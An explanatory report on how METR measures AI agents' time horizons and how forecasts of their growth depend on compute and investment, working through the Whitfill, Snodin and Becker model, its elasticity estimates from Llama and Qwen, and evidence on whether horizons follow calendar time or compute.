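# How forecasts of AI agents' time horizons depend on growth in compute and investment

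## The time horizon trend and the inputs that grew with it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line, without a person directing each step. Its time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measurement in March 2025. By METR's measurements, the time horizon of the best models grew roughly exponentially from about two seconds in 2019 (GPT-2) to about a working week in late 2026.

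Forecasters extend that line to estimate when agents will complete projects that take a person a month or a year. As time horizons grew, AI companies multiplied their spending and their use of compute, the amount of calculation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The forecasts therefore depend on whether this growth in spending and compute continues and how much of the trend it caused.

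### How METR measures a time horizon

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that people rate AI systems by the length of human task they can match. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with automatic scoring. The shortest take a person a second or so (which of these four files is a shell script?). One of about an hour asks for a script that converts data between two formats, and one of eight hours asks for a large speed-up of a program that simulates trades.
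2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. This took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without such timings, researchers estimated the length.
3. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure.
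4. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for any task length.

The curve has the form

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the agent succeeds half the time. Success reaches 80% where the whole expression inside σ equals ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. At β = 1, an agent with a 60-minute horizon succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

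Time horizons are easy to misread. They describe the difficulty of tasks by how long humans take, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human in this comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Horizons also differ by domain. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than for software.

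### The trend

Kwa and colleagues then plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. They found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks, including twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer as before. It published another update in November, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarised from press reports. The yearly multiples in the table are calculated from the doubling times.

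| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year | Longest horizon in the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× | 110 minutes (o3) | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× | 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | METR |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 6.9× | as above | METR |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 17× | as above | METR |
| Frontier models, November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | about 10× | about a work week (GPT-6 Astra and others) | Faisal |

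Some press accounts of the November update give the original chart's doubling time as four months. That is close to the post-2023 rate, but the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months.

The choice between the rows showing 3.4-fold and 17-fold growth a year makes a large difference to a forecast. The long-run slope holds up well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would bias the slope itself.

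The recent acceleration is more doubtful. METR's change of task suite alone shortened the post-2023 doubling time from 165 to 131 days, because the estimated time horizons of older models fell (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and those of newer models rose (by 55% for GPT-5). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also estimated how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, without assuming the shape of the relation. Between 2 and 30 minutes the relation is nearly flat, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in early 2025. Frontier models therefore crossed the easier range during the years when the trend seemed to steepen, and some of the steepening may come from how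 time horizons are measured.

### Where the measurement gives out

METR's January task suite measures time horizons reliably only up to about 16 hours. METR added a notice saying so to its chart on 8 May 2026, the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That model's horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

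Fitting a logistic curve requires tasks that the agent fails, and the strongest models had been failing fewer of them for months. In February, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour to time them. Lee therefore estimated that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, assuming that an experienced programmer would take the job at all. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer.

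*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's successor to that suite on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes far longer tasks than before, along with open-ended ones. The working-week figure comes from this update, and Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates. So the latest point on the chart extends the trend, but on weaker evidence than the points from 2023 to 2025. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

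Time horizons measured on work inside AI companies are lower still. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Their 50% time horizon on this work is therefore a few hours at most, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal and benchmark horizons at 80% success and found that the benchmark horizons were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He extrapolated the benchmark figures from another index, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Part of the gap also comes from which humans are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to do tasks on METR's own code. A date for "one-month AI" based on METR's chart applies only to well-specified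 work that can be checked automatically.

### The inputs

AI companies use compute for three purposes. Training compute is used to produce the models a company releases or uses. Experiment compute is used to test ideas and methods. Training and experiment compute together make up R&D compute. Inference compute is used to run finished models for customers and, increasingly, for the company's own researchers.

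Training compute has the longest public record. Amodei and Hernandez observed in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Growth has been slower since then. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these inputs, estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. Spending has grown more slowly than compute, partly because newer chips do more calculation per dollar. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

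Algorithmic progress also lets developers get more performance from the same amount of compute. Researchers measure it by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach an old level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so on these figures it grew by something like 11 to 14 times a year. This estimate is rough because Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, which leaves out later techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. All of these rates also rest on data that ends by 2024, so they describe the years behind most of the horizon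 trend better than they describe 2026.

The most recent figure for inference comes from OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Use at the 90th percentile rose 105%, to $23,000 a day. One month at one company is weak evidence for a yearly rate, and growth this fast could not last long.

Companies seldom disclose how much compute they use for experiments, so its growth rate is hard to estimate. The best public estimate, published by Epoch AI in 2025, covers only one year. It put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at about $7 billion, with about $5 billion going to R&D and about $2 billion to inference. Most of the R&D money went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. Epoch worked largely from press reports, so the shares are approximate, but only a large error would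 change their order.

This division matters for forecasts because a company that uses most of its R&D compute for experiments can keep enlarging its training runs for a while after its total compute stops growing, by taking compute from research. That leaves less compute for finding better methods, so algorithmic progress may suffer. Someone who tracks only the size of the largest training run would be late to notice that total compute had stopped growing.

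### What a line against dates leaves out

The regression in the 2025 paper uses release date as its only explanatory variable and leaves out compute, money and researchers. Since these also grew roughly exponentially, the fit cannot separate their effect from that of passing time. Extending the trend to 2030 therefore assumes that whatever drove it from 2019 to 2025 will keep growing at about the same rate.

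Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours. Their central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. On the faster 2024–2025 trend, they found a 50% probability of reaching that horizon in 2027 or earlier. They calculated the interval by perturbing their data 10,000 times for each source of noise, such as the choice of tasks, the choice of models and errors in the human timings. None of these perturbations varied inputs such as compute and investment. They acknowledged this, and wrote that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and doubts about real-world tasks.

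They thought that training models specifically to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would more likely speed up the trend than slow it. They also thought that limits on compute scaling could slow it, though algorithmic improvements would make up part of the loss. Their extrapolated date does not adjust for any of these three factors. If a shortage of power, chips or capital slows compute growth before 2030, the two-year interval is too narrow and skewed towards early dates.

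So far, date-based forecasts have mostly been too low. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she had raised her guess to allow for faster recent growth. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of her prediction, and the November figure of a work week is at about her 80th percentile.

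The cause of that surprise determines whether it should change a forecast for 2030, and the evidence about the cause conflicts. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR examined the company from inside and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of it, though Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR described as most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the economists are right, the steep recent slope will last only as long as companies can keep increasing their spending at that pace. It could outlast a slowdown in spending if METR is right and AI-assisted research does not itself need ever more compute.

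## How compute growth turns into horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a standard economic model of research to derive how a slowdown in compute would affect the time horizon. They concluded that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

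In the model, algorithmic progress also depends on compute, so it slows when compute growth slows and cannot provide the partial compensation that Kwa and colleagues expected from better algorithms.

### The two equations

Let Y be the 50% time horizon, C training compute and E experiment compute. A is the algorithmic multiplier, which measures how much further better methods stretch each unit of training compute. Effective compute is then A × C, and the first equation is

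Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The equation makes methods and compute interchangeable, so a method that halves the compute needed for the same result raises the horizon as much as doubling the size of the training run. The equation has no term for the inference budget, so if an agent's horizon rises because it has a larger budget for each task, the gain appears in the model as algorithmic progress.

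The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

It comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones of how research produces new ideas. The term E^λ means that more experiments bring faster improvement, and λ sets how much faster. Dividing both sides by A shows what β does. The percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so when β is positive, each improvement makes the next percentage gain harder to find. (This β has nothing to do with the β in METR's logistic curve.)

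The equation's only input is experiment compute, so it leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues say this could be justified if compute, not labour, is the main bottleneck in AI research, and that they adopted it mostly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. Some outside support comes from Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, who reported in a guest post for Epoch AI that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

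Applying the Jones model to AI research is a stretch. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that Jones wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year, while inputs to AI research grow several-fold a year. They add that the model sets no limit on how much research can run in parallel, although many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Whitfill is also an author of the paper that applies the Jones model here.

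### From the equations to a proportion

The derivation uses continuous growth rates, written g. A rate of 0.69 a year means doubling every year, and a rate of 1.25 means growing about 3.5-fold a year.

1. The growth rates of two quantities add when the quantities are multiplied, so effective compute grows at g_C + g_A. The horizon responds according to the elasticity γ, which is the percentage by which it rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. So g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A).
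2. Algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. If experiments outpace that balance, methods improve faster until the growing difficulty catches up. Equal growth means λ × g_E = β × g_A, so g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.
3. Substituting this into the first step gives g_Y = γ × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E).
4. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, g_R. Then g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R.

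The constant in the last line is the elasticity γ times (1 + λ/β). If a company increases its R&D compute by 1%, its training runs get 1% bigger, which is the "1" in the bracket. Its experiments also get 1% bigger, and over time they produce methods that are λ/β percent more efficient. Effective compute therefore rises by 1 + λ/β percent, and each percent lengthens the horizon by γ percent.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, and Ho and Whitfill estimate λ/β at about 0.95, which makes the constant 0.89. If R&D compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the horizon grows about threefold a year and doubles every 228 days. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days, which is fairly close given the uncertainty in each estimate.

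The published forecasts do not use these values. Whitfill and colleagues instead divide OpenAI's past horizon growth by its past compute growth, and multiply the result by projected compute growth. They chose OpenAI because it has the longest record of both. On their chart the two series have nearly the same slope, so the ratio is close to 1. Applied to OpenAI's own spending projections, the method delays some milestones by years. Both γ and λ/β cancel out, so neither affects the claim that halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

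A slowdown in compute growth would take time to have its full effect, because step 2 gives the long-run rate of algorithmic progress, not how quickly progress adjusts to that rate. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the adjustment at a matter of months. If λ is 1 and compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the half-life is about seven months, and halving compute growth lengthens it to about thirteen.

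The steady-state formula differs most from the underlying equation if experiment compute stops growing. The formula then gives no algorithmic progress, while the equation, with λ and β both set to 1, gives the same absolute improvement every year. Under the equation, methods that had been getting 3.5 times better each year would get 2.25 times better in the first year and about 1.6 times better in the second. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to train and release a model. For both reasons, its forecasts slow too early when compute growth slows.

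### What each assumption does

Whitfill and colleagues start from two observations: the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did R&D compute. Rearranging the final equation gives

γ = g_Y / (g_R × (1 + λ/β))

If every term on the right-hand side is constant, the elasticity is constant too. It did not drift during those years, even though methods and training runs changed greatly.

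The evidence that horizons grow at a constant rate is good over the whole period but poor over any short part of it. The long-run trend in METR's January 2026 update was slightly less linear than in the original. In a separate note on the limits of the measurement, METR (2026) put the error bars on a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. At the long-run rate, horizons grow by a factor of 3.5 in a year, so noise in two measurements a year apart can hide a large change in the growth rate.

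The compute series is rougher. Whitfill and colleagues built it from OpenAI's non-profit tax filings and Epoch AI's data on the company. For 2018 and 2022 they assumed that no compute went to serving users. They then converted dollars into FLOP, which meant guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them.

Newer figures put the constant ratio in doubt. The November 2026 update to METR's chart shows frontier horizons growing about tenfold a year. If the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth were still close to 1, R&D compute would also be growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in November 2026 compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Compute grows faster than spending because its price is falling, which closes part of the gap. Unless falling prices close the whole gap, or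 R&D compute is growing much faster than total spending, either something besides compute has been lengthening horizons or each unit of compute now lengthens them more than it did before 2025.

A constant elasticity is the same thing as a power law, Y = k × (A × C)^γ for some constant k, which is a straight line with slope γ on a chart with logarithmic axes. The data to 2025 only show the shape of F up to the effective compute that companies had reached by then, so a forecast for 2030 has to assume that the same slope holds well beyond that range. Whitfill and colleagues think this is reasonable, since the relation has looked like a power law over many orders of magnitude, but they say they cannot guarantee it. If the line bends downwards, the same growth in compute produces less growth in horizon, which is why their concave variant forecasts longer delays.

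The power law does not show that compute caused the horizon to grow, since anything else that grew exponentially over the same years, such as OpenAI's staff numbers, would fit about as well. Whitfill and colleagues base their causal claim on their two equations, so a reader who rejects the equations has no reason to accept the proportion.

Fixed shares of training and experiment compute allow a single number, R&D compute, to stand in for both. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues work out the error when the shares move. It is an extra term inside the bracket:

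(s_E − (λ/β) × s_C) × (g_C − g_E)

Here s_C and s_E are the shares of R&D compute that go to training and to experiments. The error disappears if compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, or if s_E equals (λ/β) × s_C, which is roughly the split a company would choose to get the most out of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues call both conditions plausible.

The condition on shares is hard to believe. With λ/β at 0.95, it requires training to take about half of R&D compute, and company accounts suggest a much smaller share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final training runs took 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, come from stock-market filings and have wide error bars, and MiniMax's drops to about 12% without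 its Hailuo models. These are shares of spending. Training's share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher, because companies keep their chips busier during final training runs than during experiments, but it is unlikely to be half. Whitfill and colleagues assume a share of one-tenth elsewhere in their own paper.

The model therefore requires the compute used for training and for experiments to grow at the same rate, and one year of accounts per company is not enough to check this. If a company's R&D compute grows 3.5-fold in a year while the share spent on training rises from 10% to 20%, then in the model the company's horizon grows about a quarter faster that year than the simple proportion predicts. The boost would be temporary, because training's share cannot keep doubling.

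Leaving labour out of the second equation also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and better methods mean more and better AI researchers, so A speeds up its own growth even with compute fixed. Whitfill and colleagues accept that this is contestable and say their model holds only until such a process begins, if it ever does. How much compute would limit progress in that case is an open question. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through one formula in which compute is a bottleneck but unlimited AI researchers still speed up software progress about 30-fold.

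The model also assumes that a company's methods improve only through its own experiments, but AI companies learn from each other and from universities too. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI's work often draws on academic research, which their measure of its inputs leaves out. If only OpenAI's compute growth slowed, the company could go on adopting ideas found elsewhere, and its horizon growth would probably slow by less than the model predicts. The proportional link between compute growth and horizon growth is more believable for a slowdown across the whole industry.

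### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models built with the same methods should fall on a straight line on a log-log plot of horizon against training compute. Better methods should raise the line without changing its slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each comes in several sizes trained with almost the same methods, so A stays roughly fixed while C varies. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran METR's own task suite on the Llama models, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight. They left the smallest Qwen model out of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, because the next size up scored close to chance.

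They then fitted one equation to all 30 data points:

log(horizon) = a constant for each pair of model family and benchmark + slope × log(training compute)

Each pair has its own constant, which sets its starting height, but all pairs share one slope. That slope explains 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the constants (R² = 0.906).

The points levelled off at the top of the compute range. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Meta trained the versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, and no single amount of text is efficient for all three. Developers of the models in METR's data probably kept text and parameters closer to a constant ratio. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study to estimate how well each model would predict text, given its size and training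 data. They then calculated the least compute that could have achieved that performance. With this adjusted compute on the horizontal axis, the shared-slope R² rose to 0.949 and the slope was about 0.454.

At an elasticity of 0.454, compute alone lengthens horizons slowly. Doubling training compute makes the horizon 1.37 times as long, and ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as long. Without better methods, a developer would need 4.6 times the compute to double the horizon.

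Whitfill and colleagues call the result broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive. The line is reasonably straight over about four orders of magnitude, but it rests on only two model families, and many of the 30 points are the same models scored on different benchmarks. Some curvature remained after the adjustment, and a curve fit the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. They also note that a constant elasticity would be consistent with other theories besides theirs.

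The test also covers only half of the theory, the part about F, which is whether compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay fixed. It doesn't test whether experiment compute drives the improvement of methods, which is the part that turns a modest elasticity into full proportionality. With λ/β at 0.95, almost half of horizon growth in the model comes from algorithmic progress, so if methods kept improving at their old pace after compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by only about a quarter.

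The 0.454 may also not apply to today's agents. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were released in 2024 and had far shorter horizons than the agents of late 2026. If some of the models in the test have horizons of 2 to 30 minutes, the range where Fithian found that horizons lengthen most easily, the slope there is steeper than it would be for agents working on tasks of several hours.

### Adding researchers

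Another appendix lets human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress. It replaces E in the second equation with E^(1−a) × L^a, where L is research labour and a is its share. Economists call this combination a Cobb-Douglas function. It means that each input can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Horizon growth becomes

g_Y = γ × [(1 + (λ/β)(1 − a)) × g_R + (λ/β) × a × g_L]

If staff and compute grow at similar rates, this reduces to the original proportion. Whitfill and colleagues think similar rates are plausible, because the same investment pays for both. If compute slows while hiring continues, the labour term sustains some of the growth.

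They use a labour share of 0.67, λ/β of 0.95 and OpenAI staff growing 1.6-fold a year, and report that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, roughly its historical pace, these inputs give a cut of 42%. The compute part of the bracket is then 1.31 × ln 3.5, or 1.64, and the labour part is 0.95 × 0.67 × ln 1.6, or 0.30, so halving compute growth takes the total from 1.94 to 1.12. Compute would have to grow almost eightfold a year for these inputs to give 45%.

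A larger mistake is that Whitfill and colleagues use 0.67 as labour's share. They took the figure from Ho and Whitfill, but in that paper it is compute's share. Ho and Whitfill based their estimate on OpenAI's research spending. In 2024 the company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, and including equity and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settled on 67%, so labour's share is about 33%.

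The staff figure is uncertain too. Ho and Whitfill estimated λ/β using OpenAI staff growth of 2.3-fold a year, not 1.6-fold. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 during 2026, a 1.8-fold increase. Those hires include product and sales staff, so the number of researchers may be growing at a different rate. The table applies the appendix's formula to each of these rates, with λ/β kept at 0.95.

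| Staff growth per year | Cut in horizon growth, labour share 0.67 | Cut in horizon growth, labour share 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Whitfill and colleagues) | 42% | 47% |
| 1.8× (OpenAI's plan for 2026) | 41% | 46% |
| 2.3× (Ho and Whitfill) | 38% | 44% |

With the correct share, all three cuts fall between 44% and 47%. The published figure of 45% is about right, although the published inputs do not produce it. Adding human researchers hardly weakens the link between compute and the horizon, because training runs and most experiments still depend on compute.

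The Cobb-Douglas function may be the wrong choice, and the available evidence does not settle the question. Ho and Whitfill describe an analysis by Whitfill and Wu of whether compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. The two looked easy to swap until Whitfill and Wu accounted for the need to run some experiments at the scale of frontier models. Compute and labour then looked like strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If they are strong complements, extra hiring would offset very little and the cut would be close to the full 50%.

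### The rate of algorithmic progress the model implies

The first step of the derivation also works backwards. With horizon growth, training compute growth and the elasticity in hand, algorithmic progress is whatever remains:

g_A = g_Y / γ − g_C

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how fast methods improve from all the non-Chinese models in METR's data that have published compute estimates, not only OpenAI's. They got a growth rate of 1.265 a year in natural logarithms, or about 3.5-fold a year. In the same units, a horizon that doubles every 207 days grows at 1.22 a year. Dividing that by 0.454, the growth in horizon per unit of growth in compute and methods combined, gives a combined rate of 2.69. Their estimate for methods is what remains if training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range of four to five.

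This estimate agrees with those made by other methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' figure for language models works out at about 2.8-fold a year, and a review of 2025 research by Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a comparable model falls threefold a year. Unlike those estimates, this one measures progress towards longer tasks and includes the gains from reinforcement learning.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 95% interval for the logarithmic rate runs from 0.667 to 3.614, equivalent to methods improving between twofold and 37-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the elasticity, since the formula divides by it. At an elasticity of 0.6 the implied rate falls to 1.8-fold a year, and at 0.35 it rises to almost eightfold. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution because their elasticity comes only from Llama and Qwen.

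The formula gives a much stranger answer for recent years. METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 is 131 days. If the elasticity is still 0.454 and training compute is still growing 4.2-fold a year, algorithms must have been improving about 17-fold a year, five or six times the rate found by other methods. Some of that could be real, since the newer models gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, which counts as algorithmic progress here. The elasticity could also be higher for newer models. In that case, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, which the forecasts assume will hold until 2030, was already changing before the end of 2025.

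## Evidence on whether the horizon follows time or compute

The time horizon and compute both grew roughly exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so a trend line based on release dates fits the record about as well as one based on compute. The two lines give different forecasts only when compute growth changes. Evidence on which is right must therefore come from periods when the growth rates of the time horizon and compute diverged. There have been a few since 2024, but the compute records for them are poor.

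### Why the years to 2025 cannot settle it

Suppose the horizon Y depends on both the date t, in years, and training compute C:

ln Y = a + θ × t + γ × ln C

Here θ is the growth that arrives each year whatever happens to compute, and γ is the elasticity. If compute grows at a constant rate g, then ln C is itself a straight line in t, and the equation reduces to

ln Y = constant + (θ + γ × g) × t

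A fit to the data recovers only the sum θ + γg. Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days makes that sum 1.22 a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, g is 1.5. The table shows three ways of splitting the sum that fit the past equally well, and its last two columns show what happens if g halves.

| What drives the horizon | θ | γ | Horizon growth per year | Growth over four years |
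|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 1.22 | 0 | 3.4× | 130× |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.454 | 2.4× | 34× |
| Compute only | 0 | 0.81 | 1.8× | 11× |

The middle row uses the elasticity that Whitfill and colleagues measured on Llama and Qwen, which is the best evidence on γ. This leaves a θ of 0.54 for the contribution of better methods. The two camps disagree about whether methods improve with calendar time or with experiment compute.

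METR's procedure gives no reason to prefer release dates over compute as the predictor of horizons. As Fithian points out, the model that estimates horizons does not use release dates, so the exponential trend over time is a purely empirical finding.

Backtests also do little to show whether the horizon follows time or compute. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends a trend line of time horizon against release date to estimate when agents will reach a workday, a workweek, a work-month and a work-year. It also fits the line to older models only and compares the result with newer ones. Such a backtest will succeed whenever compute has kept growing at its old rate, whether time or compute is the real cause.

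*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's 50% horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute instead of release date. Each tenfold increase in compute went with a roughly fivefold increase in the horizon. The fit was loose, with an R² of 0.73, and release date correlated better with the horizon than compute did.

Release date would probably correlate better with time horizon than training compute does, even if compute were the underlying cause. Compute figures are estimates, whereas release dates are known exactly, and errors in the estimates weaken the correlation. Release date also reflects improvements in methods, which training compute does not capture. For example, Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. A commenter added that METR had included only frontier models, and that the correlation with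 compute would plausibly be much stronger across models of many sizes. Epoch AI also had no compute estimates for o1, o3 or the Claude 4 models, so the comparison leaves out much of the period when the trend steepened.

The fivefold slope doesn't show whether the horizon follows time or compute. At 4.5-fold a year, training compute takes about 18 months to grow tenfold. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows about 48-fold in that time, and with an elasticity of 0.454 the horizon grows nearly sixfold. If the horizon instead depends only on time and doubles every 207 days, it grows about 6.5-fold over the same period.

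Theory offers some support for compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a mechanism from work by Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a task of length n consists of n independent steps, and the agent gets each step wrong with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a success rate q gives

n ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

An agent that fails 1% of steps has a 50% horizon of about 69 steps, and halving its error rate doubles the horizon. Error rates typically fall as a power of compute, so the horizon rises as a power of compute. If compute grows exponentially over time, so does the horizon, and the straight line on a log plot of horizon against date is a by-product of the growth in compute.

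The mechanism is too simple to rely on heavily. It implies that 50% horizons are about three times as long as 80% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found that they are four to six times as long. Real agents also notice and fix some of their mistakes, so their steps aren't independent.

### Horizon growth and compute growth since 2024

The horizon's doubling time, as measured by METR, has roughly halved since 2024. If the horizon grew in fixed proportion to training compute, compute growth should have sped up by a similar factor. The table shows how fast training compute would have had to grow to produce each later trend, using 2019 to early 2025 as the baseline, with compute growing 4.5-fold a year.

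| Models covered | Doubling time | Horizon growth per year | Compute growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (baseline) | 207 days | 3.4× | 4.5× |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 6.9× | 11× |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 17× | 33× |
| Frontier models, November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | about 10× | 17× |

The available figures for growth in compute are much lower. Epoch AI's range of four- to fivefold a year stops at 2024, and its late-2026 figures cover only spending, which grew threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the price of compute has historically fallen by around 30% a year. At that rate, those budgets would buy 4.3 to 5.7 times as much compute each year as the year before. If horizon growth stayed in fixed proportion to compute growth,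 the horizon would then double every 180 to 214 days, against the 110 or so that METR measured. The gap may be wider, since compute prices rose 30% over four months in early 2026, according to Todd.

Moving compute from research into training can't explain the gap between growth in training compute and growth in total compute for long. If total compute grows fivefold a year and training compute grows 17-fold, training's share would rise from about 10% to more than 100% within two years.

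Assuming a fixed proportion to compute therefore failed to predict the speed-up. Extending the 2019 to early 2025 trend over time failed too, since it also implied a 207-day doubling time. Unless the speed-up is largely an artefact of the measurement, something other than the date and the size of training runs must have changed. The leading candidate is heavier use of reinforcement learning.

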